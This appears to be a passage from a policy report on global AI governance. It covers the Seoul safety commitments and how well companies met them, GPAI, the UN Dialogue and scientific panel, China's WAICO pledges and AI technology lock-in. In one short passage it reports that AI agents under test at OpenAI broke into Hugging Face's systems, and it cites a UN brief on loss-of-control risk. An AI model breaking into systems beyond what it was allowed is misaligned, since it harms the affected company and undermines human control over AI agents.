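Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to assess severe risks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

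ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil-society tracker of the original sixteen signatories. By its count after the deadline of 10 February 2025, six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

More companies published frameworks later, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not done so by November 2025. The figure depends on what counts as a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, names six companies with no framework. It lists two others separately: IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting those two as compliant would raise the number of compliant signatories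 from twelve to fourteen.

It is harder to say how many of the twelve published because of the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the pledge drew on frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. At most nine companies could therefore have written their first framework because of Seoul, and some of them might have done so anyway to satisfy customers or regulators. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo written before the Paris summit and posted online later, argues that the summits' regular schedule turned general discussion into firm commitments and that the meetings strengthened safety teams inside the companies. A safety team does have a stronger case for executives to approve its framework when ministers expect it by a certain date.

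A more detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), used public disclosures to score sixteen companies on eight commitments made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent. Companies may have good reason to keep their security measures secret, so that figure could understate how well they protect the weights.

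The seven companies that signed first generally scored higher than those that joined later. The researchers suggest that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores reflect which companies chose to sign early more than any change the commitments caused. The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. That guidance may have helped, but the forum's members were also large AI developers with more staff to write policies.

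These studies mostly measure what companies published. The hardest promise in the Seoul text is to abandon a model whose risks cannot be controlled, and a company can publish an excellent framework without facing that decision.

### Why GPAI moved into the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was an attempt to give a forum a research arm. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 and launched it in June 2020 with twelve other states and the European Union. It was meant to connect AI research with policy, in line with human rights and democratic values. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A centre in Montreal supported the first two groups and one in Paris supported the other two, while the OECD provided the secretariat.

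GPAI's membership grew to 29, but the structure did not work well. Natorski, drawing on an account by former OECD official Andrew Wyckoff, writes that France and Canada dominated the organisation, its budget was uncertain and its mandate was unclear. In 2024, the members agreed to integrate GPAI more fully with the OECD's work on AI.

Wyckoff had worked for the organisation that absorbed GPAI, so GPAI's founders might give a different account. His three complaints are plausible, though, and they reinforce one another. A body with an unclear purpose has trouble persuading many governments to pay, and the few that do pay gain influence over it. WAICO could face the same difficulty more severely, because it has one sponsor and host, whereas GPAI had two.

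The merger probably brought in many of GPAI's 46 current members. If each paid the €20,000 annual fee, GPAI would raise €920,000 a year, enough for a small secretariat and some expert meetings.

### The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, through Resolution 79/325. Both are limited to civilian AI. The Panel has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or institution. It must publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe what policy should be. The Dialogue meets for one or two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary.

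The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources, and it invites governments, companies and foundations to help pay for delegates from developing countries to attend. The Dialogue still held its first full session less than eleven months later.

Attendance in Geneva was high, although the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants.

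The session produced less agreement than its attendance might suggest. In their 18-page summary, the co-chairs identified common themes, such as protecting children and closing the AI divide, but acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that universal membership gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to reach agreement beyond the lowest common denominator. At a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants called the Geneva session the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

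The Panel has produced more so far. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covered seven areas, from economic effects to human rights. The Panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel said governments face a dilemma because by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

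The Panel can also respond to events. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, the Panel announced a brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents. The brief gives all UN members the same account of what happened, which could help those without experts of their own. Its effect on their policies will take longer to appear.

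#### The American and Chinese positions

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN record of the meeting. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to an expert nominated by Russia. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

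The United States still takes part in some forums. It sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, and at its own Pax Silica summit in June it signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration rejects global standards that rivals could help write but is open to coordination on specific harms.

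China supported the Panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which fits China's case for WAICO. China has long wanted states to lead. With the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, it insisted that the Global Digital Compact "must be a States-led process".

### Whether forums mainly prepare votes elsewhere

One view is that forums matter mainly for the decisions governments later take elsewhere. For example, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two summits on military AI, then introduced a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly. The Global Dialogue on AI has a similar task. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs of the Dialogue's second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, must seek "common understandings" on priorities.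 These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact that September.

Other results have had nothing to do with votes. The Seoul frameworks came from companies, and the Panel's reports are useful to ministries even if no diplomat quotes them. Governments also use the gatherings to finish separate business. India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Preparing votes is one of several uses of a forum, and probably matters most to states with little influence beyond their vote.

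Adopting a resolution without a vote can hide earlier divisions between countries. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions this way, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. Among the early sponsors, Europe and other developed countries mostly backed the American text, while developing countries backed the Chinese one. Each text also led to an informal caucus called a "Group of Friends". The United States and Morocco lead one with about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead the other with about 80.

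### Whether WAICO could carry Chinese approaches into other bodies

In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster argues that WAICO could normalise Chinese approaches through routine work more than through declarations. He points out that institutions bring governments together, train officials, set standards and build networks, and that these activities gradually shape what counts as good practice. He fears that WAICO will spread state control of information, with little regard for international human rights law. Veronika Blablová, in the same collection, thinks WAICO may give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions".

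Suppose an official from Merova attends a WAICO course and brings home a model clause that lets each state decide which AI content to restrict. Her ministry is short of lawyers, so it puts the clause into a national regulation. Two years later, a similar sentence appears in a UN draft. It matches Merovan law, so she supports it without Beijing having to ask.

Chinese officials present WAICO as support for the UN. Their case is stronger because China backed the Panel, a UN body that the United States tried to stop. But a state can support the UN and also organise a caucus within it, as both China and the United States already do. Caster complains that China prefers the parts of the UN system dominated by governments to those where campaigners and companies have a larger role.

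The statements made in Geneva are the best evidence so far on human rights. EJIL: Talk! notes that neither the Group of 77 and China nor the Group of Friends on capacity-building mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

These omissions do not prove that China was responsible. Japan and Türkiye, which are not in the Group of 77, also left human rights out of their statements. A bloc's text can also omit something that a leading member supports, as happened with Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 in the February debate. WAICO cannot have caused the omissions, because states signed its agreement nine days after the Dialogue ended. Human rights also stayed on the UN's agenda. The resolution that created the Dialogue lists them as a topic, and the co-chairs' summary includes them among its main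 themes.

WAICO's signatories do not yet act as a bloc. Natorski found that Russia, Iran and Belarus consistently opposed AI resolutions in the General Assembly, including in years when China was promoting one of its own. Georgia joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel in February 2026, five months before it signed the WAICO agreement. WAICO would also be a fairly small caucus. The 29 states that signed at the July ceremony hold 15 percent of the Assembly's votes, and later signatories raise that to about 20 percent. The developing-country bloc of 134 states described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* holds 69 percent. WAICO might have more effect by drafting texts that this larger bloc later adopts.

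Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how members and similar non-members vote before and after WAICO starts work. Suppose members voted with China on 80 percent of AI questions before and 88 percent afterwards, while the non-members went from 76 to 81 percent. Members rose by eight points and non-members by five, so WAICO's apparent effect would be three points. That estimate could be too high, because governments already moving closer to China may be more likely to join. With only a few recorded votes on AI each year, a three-point difference could also be due to chance.

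Shared wording would be easier to trace than votes. If WAICO's Council adopted a text and members then used its distinctive phrases at the UN, researchers could follow those phrases from one draft to the next. The first opportunity may be the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, if WAICO has a working Council by then.

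## The record of bodies that deliver training, money and computing power

An agency's work is easier to count than a forum's. Outsiders can check what an agency delivered from class lists and computing bills, whereas assessing a forum can mean tracing phrases through UN drafts. It is harder to tell whether a course or grant did any good, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

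### From a country's needs to a finished project

Development agencies generally assess what a country lacks, choose projects, find the money, deliver the goods and then evaluate the results.

The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Those in the lowest tier have unstable electricity, unreliable internet, hardly any structured data and very few experts. To move up a tier, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Agencies therefore often have to help governments work out what support to ask for.

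Choosing projects means comparing costs over several years. Suppose Merova needs a cluster of AI chips one day in five. Buying one costs $2 million, and electricity, repairs and staff add $500,000 a year, for a total of $4.5 million over five years. Renting the same computing power full time over those five years would cost $10 million, so renting it one day in five would cost $2 million. Owning is cheaper only if Merova uses the cluster more than 45 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the UN report suggests that countries in the lowest two tiers start with a little local capacity and cloud services.

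How a project is funded depends on whether it can earn money. A data centre with paying customers can repay a loan, but a course for tax officials earns no income to repay one. The UN report predicts that private investors will stay away from the lowest tiers, where returns are too low for the risk, and names domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid as alternatives.

Delivery and evaluation differ from one kind of good to another.

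| Good | What an agency can supply | Cost that remains afterwards | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Courses, teachers, later advice | Salaries high enough to keep the trainees | Trainees still in post and doing work they could not do before |
| Data | Recording, cleaning and labelling | Regular updates | Fewer errors in the local language |
| Computing power | Machines or cloud credit | Electricity, repairs, renewal | Hours of use by local teams |
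| Models | Adaptation of an open-weight model | Testing and updating | Better results than the unadapted model on local tasks |
| Applications | A working tool and help in introducing it | Support and maintenance | Better outcomes than in similar districts without the tool |

Counting certificates or machines is much easier than looking for the signs in the last column, so an agency can meet all its targets without anyone knowing whether it helped.

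### What China pledged in July 2026

In his speech to the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping pledged that over five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, develop AI application centres with six regional groups, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026).

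WAICO has made no comparable promise. The priorities for it that Xinhua reported two days later included no sums or targets.

The pledge is to give developing countries in general 1,000 training places a year. If WAICO's other 37 founding members received all of them, each would get about 27. If the places were shared equally among the 130 or so developing countries in the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight. Seven or eight places could make a real difference to Merova's small digital ministry, but hardly any to Indonesia or Brazil. Course length also matters, since a place could mean a three-day seminar or a year of study.

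Chatham House says the places are provided through the regional centres, but the ministry lists places and centres as separate commitments. If Chatham House is right, the six regional groups may have some influence over who attends. These groups are ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are outside WAICO, but each belongs to at least one of the groups. A country can therefore benefit from China's pledges without joining WAICO.

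The MAZU pledge extends an existing programme. China's weather agency launched the system at the 2025 conference and gave a version for cities to Djibouti and Mongolia, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025). In April 2026 the agency's head said that weather services in more than 40 countries had used MAZU through the cloud since 2024, and that Pakistan and Ethiopia had customised versions (Gansu Provincial Government's *China boosts global climate cooperation with AI-supported early warning system*). The promise to reach 30 countries therefore needs a definition of what counts. Thirty customised systems with trained forecasters would be a substantial addition, but if cloud accounts count, China had passed the target before announcing it.

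China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development on the same day. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives, which cover data, computing power, open-source communities, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety, and AI for the common good. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds international platforms for industrial cooperation and uses of AI in fields such as health care, farming and education. Neither summary gives a budget or an amount of computing power.

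Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan doesn't mention WAICO by name. The plan's subjects overlap heavily with WAICO's functions, but a Chinese ministry can carry out a Chinese plan without a vote in WAICO's Council.

| Commitment | Who made it | Quantity | What would settle whether China kept it |
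|---|---|---|---|
| Training | China | 5,000 places in five years | Course lengths, and a list of places by country |
| Regional centres | China | Six partner groups | Staff, budgets and projects at each centre |
| MAZU | China | 30 countries | A rule for what counts as use |
| Action plan | China's planning agency and other departments | None in the published summaries | Budgets and deadlines for each initiative |
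| Capacity-building as a priority | WAICO | None | A first budget from the Council |

China has some record of delivering training. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, reports that China held several AI workshops after the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building and launched more courses in 2026. Qazi is more cautious, noting that the 2025 conference also produced an action plan, but that observers found its public details thin.

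Some governments want help that China has not promised in any specific amount. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power in his speech in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global. Training costs far less than providing these. If each of the 5,000 training places cost $10,000, a hypothetical figure, the pledge would cost $50 million, or $10 million a year.

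### What other providers offer

Guterres wants a global fund to help developing countries with skills, data, affordable computing power and what he calls inclusive ecosystems. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, UN Geneva (2026) reported. Divided among the same 130 or so countries, that would be about $23 million each. In July, he told the Shanghai conference that the UN would soon propose a specific fund. He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for building AI capacity.

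Raising the money will be difficult. Official development aid fell by a record 23 percent in 2025, according to International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. The same issue reports that the UN's deputy head warned that the UN development system's revenue could fall 21 percent by 2027. American programmes have suffered too. The State Department launched a partnership on inclusive AI with large technology companies in 2024, but Lawfare describes its status as unclear. A modest Chinese offer is worth more to a poor country when other donors are withdrawing.

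The World Bank works on a much larger scale. In December 2024 donors promised $23.7 billion to the International Development Association, its fund for the poorest countries. Because the fund has good credit, it can borrow against its assets and, by also reusing repayments, provide $100 billion of grants and cheap loans over three years, about four dollars for each dollar from donors. The money has to cover roads, clinics and schools as well as digital projects, so the total is a poor guide to how much will go to AI.

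The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has little money of its own for projects. With companies and other UN bodies, it runs a training platform called the AI Skills Coalition, which aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025. That target is ten times China's yearly number, but an online course costs far less than a seminar in Shanghai, and participants probably learn less from it.

Current AI is a foundation that began at the Paris summit in February 2025, with support from France, philanthropies and companies. It pays for open data sets and tools that serve the public. Saudi Arabia and four other states founded the Digital Cooperation Organization in 2020. It has its headquarters in Riyadh and has sixteen members, including Pakistan and Oman, which have also signed the WAICO agreement. The organization is perhaps the closest existing body to WAICO in legal form. Much of its AI work consists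 of policy tools, such as a questionnaire that developers can use to assess the ethics of a system.

| Provider | Money | AI output or target |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion target | None yet |
| World Bank's fund for the poorest countries | $100 billion over three years, for every sector | Digital projects among many others |
| ITU | About 160 million Swiss francs a year, for all its work | 10,000 trainees in 2025 (target) |
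| Current AI | $400 million at its launch; target of $2.5 billion over five years | Open data sets and tools |
| Digital Cooperation Organization | Members' contributions | Policy tools and skills programmes |
| China's July pledges | No published sum | 5,000 places, six centres, MAZU in 30 countries |

The amounts in the table are not strictly comparable, because some are targets, some are promises and one is a yearly budget. Still, none of the bodies devoted to AI or digital policy has yet shown that it can pay for computing power in dozens of poor countries.

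### A Chinese-founded bank that shares control

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is the closest precedent for a Chinese-founded body that delivers money. Xi proposed it in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany, France and Australia. The United States and Japan did not join. WAICO has no OECD members, so it starts with fewer possible funders.

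The bank's Articles of Agreement (2015) set its capital at $100 billion. Members pay in a fifth of this and promise the rest if the bank needs it to meet its debts. These promises help the bank borrow cheaply, and it lends out what it borrows. WAICO, which is not a bank, would have to spend its income directly.

China subscribed about 30 percent of the capital and holds roughly 26.5 percent of the votes. The largest decisions, such as electing the president or amending the articles, need three-quarters of the votes, so the other members cannot take them without China. These decisions also need the support of two-thirds of the governors, and each member appoints one governor, so China can't take them alone either. This fits the prediction that large contributors get more control, whereas WAICO's equal votes do not.

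The bank built its reputation by working with older lenders. In June 2016 it approved its first four projects, worth $509 million in total, three of them jointly with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Under an agreement between the two banks, the World Bank prepares and supervises their joint projects using its own environmental and social rules, which allowed the new bank to lend before it had many staff. The new bank adopted its own environmental and social rules in 2016 and later set up an office for complaints from people affected by its projects.

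An AI agency could begin the same way. WAICO might pay for half of an ITU course and use the ITU's teachers and tests. But there are fewer experienced partners for AI than for roads, and rules on land and pollution don't cover a model that wrongly denies people benefits.

The evidence on whether politics influences the bank's lending is mixed. India has been its largest borrower, although Indian and Chinese troops fought on their border in 2020. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank put its business with Russia and Belarus on hold. Both cases suggest that the bank does not simply reward China's friends. But Bob Pickard, its Canadian head of communications, resigned in 2023 and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank rejected the accusation, and Canada suspended its participation.

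Chinese bilateral aid has followed politics more clearly. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) examines Chinese finance to Africa from 2000 to 2013. Countries that voted with China at the UN or did not recognise Taiwan tended to receive more aid on generous terms, while commercial loans followed economic interests. This is a correlation, and governments may vote with China for reasons that also attract aid. The pattern still suggests why a small country might prefer to apply to a bank with published rules and many shareholders.

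A new lender can also displace lending by an existing one. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2023), in *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank*, estimated that developing countries among the AIIB's founders took on about a fifth fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects after the AIIB opened. Counting only the AIIB's loans would therefore overstate what borrowers gained. WAICO courses could likewise replace ITU courses that officials would otherwise have taken.

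### Effects of Chinese aid and of digital training

Donors choose where their money goes, so a simple comparison of countries with and without aid is misleading. If China favours countries that are about to grow, its aid will look effective even if it has no effect on growth.

Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Aid, China, and Growth* (2021), using data on Chinese projects in 138 countries from 2000 to 2014. China funds more projects abroad when it produces more steel and holds more foreign currency, and the largest increases go to countries that regularly receive its projects. They compared how growth changed in regular and occasional recipients as China's steel output and currency holdings rose and fell. One additional project raised a country's economic growth by between 0.41 and 1.49 percentage points two years after China committed to it.

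The estimate assumes that Chinese steel output has no other effect that differs between regular and occasional recipients. It applies best to projects that depend on surplus steel, such as roads, railways and power lines. A data centre is partly a construction project, so it may be similar in some ways. The estimate gives almost no guide to the value of a two-week seminar, which uses no steel.

Isaksson and Kotsadam (2018), in *Chinese Aid and Local Corruption*, matched Chinese project sites with surveys of more than 98,000 people in 29 African countries. People near active projects reported more corruption than people near the sites of future ones. Comparing these two groups helps to remove differences between the places that China chooses and those it doesn't. The researchers did not find the same pattern around World Bank projects. In AI projects, the risk of corruption is probably greatest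 in contracts for buildings and equipment, where an official can ask for a share.

Studies of training have used lotteries to assign places, which gives stronger evidence. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (McKenzie, 2017) reviewed experiments with vocational courses and found that they raised employment by about 2.3 percentage points on average, so of every 100 people offered a place, two or three found a job they would not otherwise have had.

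Digital courses can move people into a different kind of work without making them more likely to have a job. *Can Job Training Decrease Women's Self-Defeating Biases?* (Croke, Goldstein and Holla, 2017) followed applicants to a computing and business-services course in five Nigerian cities, which offered places by lottery. Two years later, applicants who had been offered a place were 26 percent more likely to work in that sector than those who had not, but no more likely to be employed.

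Programmes that supply only equipment have done worse. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) studied a programme that gave laptops to pupils in rural Peru. The study covered more than 300 schools, and in those where the programme ran, the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18. After about fifteen months, the researchers found no improvement in mathematics or language. A donor that sends AI chips to a university without paying for teachers or technicians should expect similarly poor results.

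*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on AI. In its experiment, some Kenyan business owners got an AI adviser on their phones and others got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to sales and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. Newer models may give better advice, but the result suggests that access to AI can widen gaps within a country while narrowing the gap between countries.

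None of these experiments tested anything close to a seminar for civil servants, who already have jobs. For them, the useful outcomes would be a better tender, a working service or a sounder regulation. China or WAICO could test whether seminars produce these by asking each ministry to nominate twice as many qualified people as there are places, then drawing lots for the places.

Even then, small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose half of untrained officials complete an AI project within two years. With 1,000 trained officials and 1,000 others, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if training raised that share by at least 6 percentage points or so. With all 5,000 trainees and 5,000 others, they would still need a rise of about 3 points. Even after five years of courses, researchers could easily miss an effect as small as the 2.3 points in McKenzie's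 review.

### Whether WAICO would add anything to bilateral aid

Writing for CEIAS in August, Veronika Blablová described WAICO as a container for projects that China already runs country by country. The July pledges fit that description well, because China made them, two of the three extend existing work, and countries outside WAICO can benefit. She also wrote that little was known about the organisation's funding or specific initiatives.

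Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University argues in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* that WAICO could turn separate commercial projects into a more stable network that combines technology, training and finance. He points to the China–ASEAN AI centre, which already links Chinese technology with local needs in health care, transport and farming. But he also expects such cooperation to deepen countries' links with Chinese models and standards, so countries may become dependent on them even as they benefit.

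In the same article, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University calls the idea that China would use technical assistance to impose its values "a far-fetched fantasy", and says China would welcome American participation. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China is more critical of China's motives, but still thinks the offer to developing countries is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up technology bodies. A course can be good whatever the donor's motives, so Merova could learn a lot from a sponsor that also wanted customers.

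Pooling can save money whatever the members' motives. Suppose ten countries each need a computing cluster one day in five, and their needs are unrelated. Buying its own cluster at the price in the earlier example would cost each country $4.5 million over five years. Four shared clusters would be enough on 97 percent of days and would cost each country $1.8 million, slightly less than the $2 million it would pay to rent. The saving disappears if everyone needs the machines in the same week, such as before a common reporting deadline. Some governments may also refuse to send health or tax records to another country's data centre.

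Pooling also helps with courses. One team can write teaching material for several countries that share a language, and a small ministry fills in one application instead of five. Members could agree on rules for awarding places, which would protect a country from losing places because it voted against a donor at the UN. Bilateral aid lacks this protection, though it is often quicker because only two governments have to agree.

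The AIIB shows that a multilateral body can add something even when its founder keeps lending bilaterally. Other governments supplied about 70 percent of its capital, and older banks shared their staff and rules. WAICO has neither advantage yet. It could gain some of the same benefits if a second government put money into its projects, or if the ITU or a development bank ran courses with it. Kazakhstan's president has offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global, but providing premises is a small contribution compared with paying a share of the running costs.

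Once courses begin, a list of trainees by country would allow a direct check of Blablová's description. It will have proved accurate if officials from WAICO members receive no more places than officials from similar non-member countries, and China still pays for all of them. A larger share for members would show that joining brings a benefit. Evidence of pooling would have to come from accounts showing money from several governments and spending on projects that the Council chose.

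## Evidence on shared technological spheres

A shared technological sphere can grow out of hundreds of purchases that nobody adds up, whereas an agency keeps accounts of what it delivers. Evidence on spheres therefore comes mostly from market data and from what happened to buyers of earlier technology. The evidence also differs between layers of the technology, since a country can run a Chinese model on American chips.

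### What holds each layer together

| Layer | What ties users to it | What they keep if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Software written for one maker's chips | The machines, until they wear out |
| Cloud | Stored data, long contracts, tools that work only with one provider | Their data, if they copied it in time |
| Closed model | Programs built around the developer's service | Nothing that runs |
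| Open-weight model | Programs adjusted to the model's habits | The version they downloaded |
| Applications | Staff who know one system, and years of records in its format | The old version, without updates |
| Rules | Tenders and tests that assume one specification | The rules themselves, which they can rewrite |

Chinese AI companies remain tied to American chips. Engineers in Shanghai told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*) that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, so Chinese developers still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware, which they reached through partners abroad. Triolo expects Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, to keep training its main models on Nvidia chips if it can get enough of them, because Nvidia's programming software is mature and Moonshot's researchers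 work faster with it. So far, these advantages have outweighed Moonshot's strong political reasons to buy Chinese chips.

Huawei has responded by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 of them so that they work like one large computer. Graylin judges this expensive but workable for training models, and much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer. That cost matters more to a country like Merova, which will use models but never train a large one.

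Either sponsor could also restrict access to models. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová notes that Washington briefly applied export licences to foreign access to Anthropic's models, and thinks such changes make China look like the more predictable partner. But Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. If Beijing did restrict access, a ministry that had planned to use a model's next version might never get it.

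### When a country would switch

A simple model brings these ties together. A country stays with system A as long as

*v*(A) + *n*(A) ≥ *v*(B) + *n*(B) − *c*

where *v* is what a system is worth on its own, *n* is the extra benefit of using the same system as other countries, and *c* is the cost of switching from A to B.

Merova's tax service runs on system A, which is worth $6 million to the government over five years by itself, plus $3 million because two neighbours use it too. System B would be worth $8 million by itself, but fewer neighbours use it, so that benefit is $2 million. Staying with A is worth $9 million, and moving to B is worth $10 million before the cost of switching. Merova will therefore move only if the switch costs less than $1 million.

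| What Merova has to replace | Cost of switching | What B is worth after that cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model, the cloud contract, training and tests | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | Stay |
| An open-weight model, the cloud contract and tests | $2.4 million | $7.6 million | Stay |
| An open-weight model only, on the same machines | $0.8 million | $9.2 million | Switch |

Open weights reduce the cost of changing the model, but in the middle row the cloud contract and the tests are enough to stop Merova from switching. It switches only when it can replace the model without changing anything else.

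The table also measures the supplier's power. In the top row, staying is worth $3 million more than leaving, so A's supplier could raise its price by almost that much without losing Merova. In the middle row it could raise its price by about $1.4 million, and in the bottom row it has already lost Merova.

Low switching costs do not always prevent lock-in. If a third neighbour adopts A and the network benefit rises to $4 million, staying is worth $10 million to Merova, and it keeps A even when switching costs only $0.8 million. All four countries might be better off with B, yet none wants to switch alone. This is the coordination game again. An organisation in which the four governments already meet could help them switch together, or it could help the sponsor of A keep them from switching.

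### Where Chinese and American systems are in use

Chinese developers are strongest in open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Models from Chinese developers made up about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, and models from American companies about 16 percent. Much of the rest came from individuals and community groups.

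| Layer | Measure | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Hugging Face downloads, year to August 2025 | 16% | 17% |
| Cloud | World spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2025 | Over 60% (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) | About 4% (Alibaba) |
| Chips in use | Computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, UN panel's 2026 estimate | 75% | 15% |

The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market-research company. The last row shows where the computers are, not who made their chips. It understates the American lead in chips because many machines in China and elsewhere use Nvidia's.

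Downloads are a poor measure of dependence. One developer may download a model fifty times for automatic tests, while a hospital that relies on a model may have downloaded it once. Actual use is a better measure. *State of AI* (2025), published by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports use on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of the text passing through the service over a year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. These developers change models easily, so their choices may be a poor guide to those of governments.

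Use also varies by country. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. All four countries later signed the WAICO agreement. These figures are weak evidence that a shared sphere is forming, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of the four, so many users had little choice. Microsoft also found that DeepSeek was unusually popular in Africa, where American services are mostly available. That is better evidence of demand, though Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in the comparison.

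Huawei has had far fewer chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. That is enough for only about 24 clusters the size of the Atlas 950. Triolo expects more Chinese-made clusters by the end of 2026, but thinks the first users of the new system will be Chinese state-backed clouds, telecoms operators and laboratories.

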